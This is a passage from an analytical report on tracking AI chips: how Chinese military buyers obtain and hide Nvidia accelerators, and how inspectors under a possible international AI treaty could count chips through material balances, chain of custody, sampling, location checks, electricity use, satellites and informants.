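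Some notices conceal the buyer's name. According to The Wire China, this generally indicates a sensitive, state-controlled organisation, so the notice is suspicious but the analyst can't investigate the buyer. Other notices disappear. Both of Northwestern Polytechnical's notices for H200s were inaccessible by 12 November, one of them only three weeks after its date. The requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online either. Many institutions also publish only in local or internal outlets that commercial databases don't cover.

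Renting computing time hides military use of the hardware even further. WireScreen found that the PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force awarded Paratera, a commercial provider, a 20-million-yuan contract for computing time. At 10 yuan per chip-hour, that would pay for about 230 accelerators running continuously for a year. Anyone tracing the chips would find an ordinary company. This contract was public, but a front company could sign a similar one without revealing its client.

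The PLA has also tried to combine Nvidia accelerators with approved Chinese-brand servers. A search for Nvidia's name would miss such an order if the tender notice named only the server brand. Finding no tender is therefore weak evidence that an organisation has no chips, especially for the most important programmes.

### Does China's military need Nvidia's chips?

Nvidia argues that the Chinese military does not need its products. Its spokesman John Rizzo told *The New York Times* that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, far more than the military has requested. He added that China has "more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications". Jensen Huang has argued that the PLA can't rely on American chips because of the security risk. When Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that military-linked universities were seeking H200s, an Nvidia spokesperson called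 it "silly" to think the military would rely on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs".

Some evidence supports parts of this. Chinese production of about 900,000 H100-equivalents would more than cover the projects in the published requests, even if most of it went to companies. Chinese rules encourage the military to buy domestic technology, and the Jamestown Foundation found that suppliers had won PLA contracts partly by offering Huawei chips. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* reports that Chinese commentators also worry about depending on a supplier that Washington can cut off, as it did with the H20.

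The military doesn't have to train a leading model from scratch, so the comparison with 100,000-chip systems is misleading. Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, called an eight-chip server "research lab-scale" but said it was enough to adapt a freely available Chinese model for autonomous weapons or cyber operations, and that the work would run significantly faster on H200s than on Chinese chips. Demand is also higher than Nvidia's "few dozen". Northwestern Polytechnical alone bought or rented more than 50 accelerators in 2026, and WireScreen's records come from nearly every branch of the armed forces.

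A nominee to lead the National Security Agency told Congress that the PLA was "aggressively" seeking American chips, according to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*. The procurement records support the claim that the PLA wants these chips, but they don't show that it couldn't manage without them.

The PLA's reaction to export controls is the best available test of whether it needs American chips. Costello found that the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which works for the PLA's cyber force, failed to complete some purchases of these chips after the controls of 2022 and 2023 and had to advertise them again in another form. The military lowered some of its technical requirements and took about a year to find new suppliers. It would have had little reason to do this if Chinese chips had been as good at the time. But those purchases came before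 Huawei's large production increase in 2025, so the military's need for Nvidia chips may have fallen since.

The small orders in public tenders don't show how much the military uses Nvidia's chips, since its largest projects may never appear there. They also give no reason to assume a large hidden stock. The records suggest that parts of the PLA and its partner universities prefer Nvidia chips for some work and can get them in small numbers, but that most of China's military AI could probably run on Chinese hardware.

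## Counting chips under an international agreement

If states agreed to limit AI development, they would probably have to declare their chips. Analysts could then check a government's declaration instead of estimating its stock entirely from outside evidence. No such agreement exists. Scher and colleagues have drafted one, but they acknowledge that the political will for it is missing. Declarations would make a count far more accurate, but chips sold before the counting began would remain a serious problem.

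### Balancing the account

Inspectors could apply to a whole country the material balance that analysts have tried on Megaspeed:

expected stock = opening stock + production + imports − exports − retirements

Inspectors would then count the chips and subtract the result from the expected stock. Nuclear inspectors call this difference "material unaccounted for". At a plant that handles powders and liquids it is almost never zero, because some material sticks to the pipes and no measurement is exact. Inspectors therefore look for a difference too large for measurement error to explain. This can be a weak test at a large plant. If a plant handled 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty would be 80 kg, ten times the amount the IAEA estimates a state might need to make a bomb (8 kg).

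Chips should be easier to account for, because they are separate objects with serial numbers. If inspectors registered every chip at the factory, the account should balance almost exactly. Most of the uncertainty comes from chips sold before the register began. The table gives an invented example for a country with about 2 million H100-equivalents (H100e).

| Entry | H100e | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
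| Opening stock | 1,500,000 | 90,000 |
| Plus production | 400,000 | 40,000 |
| Plus imports | 300,000 | 15,000 |
| Minus exports | 50,000 | Negligible |
| Minus retirements | 150,000 | 15,000 |
| Expected stock | 2,000,000 | About 100,000 |

If the errors are independent, their combined size is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 100,000 H100e or 5 per cent. If inspectors counted 1,960,000, the missing 40,000 could be in a secret data centre, or the opening figure could have been too high, and inspectors could not tell which from the account. Even perfect records of everything after the first day would reduce the error only to 90,000.

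Repeated counts would help inspectors distinguish a mistake in the opening stock from a later loss. The mistake stays the same from year to year, so if 40,000 chips were missing one year and 70,000 the next, and the records in between were good, inspectors would know that another 30,000 had disappeared between the counts.

However, an account can balance and still be wrong. If a government left 100,000 chips out of the opening stock and kept them away from inspectors, the expected stock and the count would both be too low by the same amount, so nothing would appear to be missing. The IAEA's older inspections had the same weakness because they concentrated on declared facilities.

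A worldwide agreement would reduce this problem, because a smuggled chip would be missing from the country it left. If a company secretly moved chips from Malaysia to China, Malaysia would have fewer chips than its records showed, even if China never declared them. Inspectors would learn roughly how many chips to look for, though not where they had gone.

The account should list each chip model separately, with counts converted to H100 equivalents (H100e) only at the end. Otherwise an operator could replace a new chip with several old ones without changing the total.

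### What limits a 5 per cent error could support

In 90 days, the unresolved 100,000 H100e could complete a training run more than half the estimated size of Grok 4's. Whether that matters depends on what the agreement forbids. The training times below assume 40 per cent utilisation.

| Possible rule | Could the balance support it? |
|---|---|
| At most 3 million H100e in the country | Yes, because the total is unlikely to exceed 2.1 million |
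| At most 2.05 million H100e in the country | No, because the true total could be on either side of the limit |
| No training run above 10²⁸ operations | Largely, because the unresolved chips would need about eight years |
| No training run above 10²⁷ operations | Only weakly, because they would need about nine and a half months |
| No training run above 10²⁴ operations | No, because they would need about seven hours |
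| No unmonitored cluster above 16 H100e | No, because they could fill thousands of such clusters |

These answers concern only the chips that inspectors can't account for. To enforce a limit on training, inspectors would also have to monitor what the counted chips do.

The last two rules come from Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek V3, and require approval for runs above 10²². Inspectors would need a national balance with an error below 0.001 per cent to show that nobody had a spare cluster of more than 16 H100e. No plausible account of 2 million chips would be that accurate, so the treaty depends on inspections and intelligence as well as counting.

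A fixed error in the chip count would also matter more each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of AI capability to a third every year. If that continued for two years, 100,000 chips could train a model that would take 900,000 today. This is one reason their treaty would restrict algorithm research as well as computing power. An agreement that didn't restrict research would have to keep lowering its limits on computing power, which would require increasingly accurate counts.

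### Chips sold before counting began

China's initial stock of chips would be especially hard to establish. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have access to between 1.8 million and 4.8 million H100 equivalents of computing power. That range is far too wide to count the stock to within 5 per cent, so China's cooperation would be essential.

Four proposals deal with the problem in different ways. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, published *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* in November 2024 and its draft treaty a year later. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the US think tank RAND, described six layers of checks. The same month, *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford University report by Harack, Trager and colleagues,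 assessed which kinds of AI agreement states could verify.

| Proposal | Cooperation assumed | Chips sold earlier |
|---|---|---|
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Strong political will, although some states might spend billions of dollars on cheating | Governments report them, and inspectors, company records and intelligence agencies help to find others |
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China lead a coalition and admit inspectors | Owners register them, and suppliers provide sales records for the previous few years |
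| Baker and colleagues | States declare large clusters and how they use them, but may lie | Inspectors might be able to confirm many owners and locations afterwards |
| Harack and colleagues | States accept monitoring equipment in data centres, perhaps even for secret work | Existing hardware is enough for some agreements, while others need new equipment |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that millions of chips already exist and that nobody appears to have tracked them centrally. It suggests that governments could locate "a significant fraction" of them with new laws and strong political support. That could fall well short of the 95 per cent in the example.

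The draft treaty is more ambitious, giving governments 120 days to find and register every cluster above 16 H100e. Yet its timetable for the search puts clusters above 10,000 H100e under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, and allows two years for the smallest. The two-year timetable is more believable because a few large sites hold most of the world's AI chips, so inspectors could account for most of the stock quickly but would need much longer for the rest.

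Smuggled chips would probably be among the last to be counted, because owners who fear losing them may not register them. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The treaty's drafters suggest that governments could buy chips, or offer cheap electricity to owners who move them to monitored sites. Sales records would help too, but a record of a sale to a Malaysian company doesn't show who has the chips now.

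Baker and colleagues have an easier task because they want to monitor only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so inspectors could ignore most small clusters. But 100,000 unresolved H100e could still fill 20 clusters of 5,000. Their six layers of verification are security features inside chips, devices that record network traffic, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues argue that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part. Precise monitoring of declared chips would therefore not make up for a poor search for undeclared ones.

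Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed difficult conditions. In their scenario, developers can train one model across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, and algorithms improve quickly. Armed forces and intelligence agencies also use AI for secret work that a treaty might have to cover. They concluded that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could do so after five years of serious effort. One scheme would need special monitoring hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides trust to analyse the results. That hardware could monitor older chips at a declared site, but it would not help inspectors find an undeclared one.

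### Tracking chips or searching for data centres

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that inspectors should focus on tracking chips, because a determined state could hide a medium-sized data centre. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes use. About 500 data centres worldwide have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, so such a cluster could share one with ordinary computers. Inspecting every data centre would also be wasteful, since more than 80 per cent of their electricity goes to work other than AI. By contrast, fewer than 20 factories print the circuits for the most advanced AI chips.

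This argument is strong for future chips, because inspectors can register them at the factory. It is much weaker for chips already in use, because inspectors may have to find the building a chip is in if nobody recorded where it went.

Tracking new chips would also require access to every factory that makes them. The draft treaty would halt production of AI chips at any factory where inspectors couldn't track the output. Inspectors would monitor the production of memory and processor dies as well as final assembly, so estimates of a Chinese factory's output would no longer depend on outsiders' guesses about its yield. China would have to open some of its most sensitive factories to inspectors, and the United States would have to accept similar inspections of its own.

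### Following chips from factory to scrap

A chain of custody is a continuous record of who held an item, where, and when it changed hands. Under the draft treaty, each government would register its clusters, listing the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. It would update the register every 90 days and give at least 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. Inspectors could watch the transfer.

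A chain of custody would fill gaps in trade records. A customs declaration covers only a border crossing, but a chain of custody would also cover a sale within Malaysia or a move from a warehouse to a data centre. It would also record more than the shipment reports that BIS requires under its November 2026 rule, which don't have to include serial numbers.

Inspectors also need records of retired chips. If the country in the example wrote off 150,000 H100e a year without proof, the write-offs alone could hide more computing power than the 5 per cent error. Under the treaty, a broken or surplus chip would therefore count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction.

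Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. Baker and colleagues propose checking random samples from manufacture to destruction. The chance of choosing at least one missing chip is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share missing)ⁿ

Here n is the number of chips in the sample. If 5 per cent of the registered chips were missing, a sample of 59 would include at least one missing chip with 95 per cent probability. If 10,000 of 2 million were missing, inspectors would need a sample of about 600 for the same probability. To detect the loss of only 16, they would need about 370,000. Sampling can therefore detect large removals with few inspections, but it is a poor way to enforce a limit of 16 chips. It also can't detect chips that were never on the register.

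One missing chip might be a clerical error, so inspectors would investigate before drawing a conclusion. They would also need a better identifier than a printed label, since the Super Micro defendants allegedly moved labels from one server to another. A secret digital key built into each chip could let inspectors verify its identity electronically, as long as nobody had copied the key.

### Checking a chip's location electronically

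The same kind of key could help inspectors check where a chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its key, and the server measures the delay. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A chip whose reply reached a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds could be at most 1,500 km away, so it could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shanghai. A slow reply is less informative because a busy network can also cause a delay. The method is good at confirming that a chip is in the right region, but it doesn't identify the building or the person using the chip.

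The result depends on the security of the key, because if someone extracted it, another device could answer in the chip's place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that the H100 has a suitable key, but that existing chips probably could not withstand an attack by a capable state with physical access. Baker and colleagues are also sceptical, citing Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in similar security features made by Intel and AMD.

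New chips with better protection would take at least two years to develop, according to MIRI's earlier paper. A separate secure processor, sealed in a tamper-proof case with an existing chip, might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. But technicians would need access to each chip to install the processor, so they would first have to find the chips by other means.

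In early December 2026, mandatory chip tracking was still only a proposal in US law because Congress had not yet passed the annual defence act. Nvidia had already announced that it would require location software at some foreign cloud companies.

Nvidia's requirement could make ordinary diversion riskier. The Blackwell rack in Shanghai became known only about a year after Gigabyte delivered it to Malaysia. Working location software might have shown within days that the rack had moved, or at least that it had stopped reporting. A rack that stops reporting would be a reason to inspect, but it might only have lost its network connection.

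The requirement would be much less useful for verifying a treaty, because it covers some of one company's customers, but a treaty count would also have to include Huawei's chips and older hardware. Scher and colleagues point out that owners can refuse software updates. China might distrust location reports from an American company's software, just as the United States might distrust reports from Huawei's. Both governments would need to examine the system or rely on inspectors.

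### Electricity, satellites and informants

To look for chips that a government had left out of its account, inspectors could use outside evidence, starting with electricity use. At the earlier MIRI paper's rate of 6 megawatts for 5,000 H100s, the unresolved 100,000 would need about 120 megawatts. A single site using that much would be hard to hide, but 20 sites using 6 megawatts each might not stand out. Electricity use can also reveal an error at a declared site. If an operator registered 20,000 H100s but the building used 60 megawatts, inspectors should ask what was using the other 36.

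This check becomes less sensitive as chips improve. The same paper estimates that computing performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. After three years at that rate, new chips could provide 100,000 H100e of computing capacity using about 29 megawatts, a quarter of the original amount.

Satellite images can show a major data centre's large buildings, electrical substations and waste heat, and collecting them doesn't require the host government's permission. However, a factory can also have a substation and produce a lot of heat. Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting other heavy users of electricity, such as aluminium smelters, to make sure that nobody has converted them into data centres. An inspector inside the building would recognise a data centre immediately.

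Their ratings of each method's usefulness for checking another country's declarations show how much depends on the size of the cluster.

| Method | 100,000 H100e | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity monitoring | High | High | None | None | None |
| Satellite and aerial images | High | High | Some | None | None |
| Inspections | High | High | High | High | Some |
| Interviews and human intelligence | Some | Some | Some | Some | Some |
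| Whistleblowers | High | High | High | High | High |

These are the researchers' judgements, not test results, and the rating for whistleblowers looks optimistic because a cluster of 16 chips needs very few staff and a government could choose people it trusted. Baker and colleagues say, more cautiously, that the value of whistleblowers depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Large projects are more exposed to whistleblowers. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors, not counting the Microsoft staff who provided the computing infrastructure.

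Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and searches for undeclared clusters as supplements, because a state could get round them. But a state that hides a site from satellites may need more builders, suppliers and officials, any of whom could tell inspectors. If satellites, electricity records and informants each had an independent 50 per cent chance of revealing a hidden site, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 88 per cent. The chance would be lower for a small site inside an ordinary data centre, which could escape both satellites and electricity monitoring.

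A tip or an unusual power reading would rarely prove a violation on its own, but it could help inspectors choose which building to visit. If they found 5,000 unregistered chips there, they could use the serial numbers to trace the original sales and look for other chips from the same orders. They could then correct the opening stock as well as that site's entry. If they found no unregistered chips, they would have ruled out one building but would still have to account for the missing chips.
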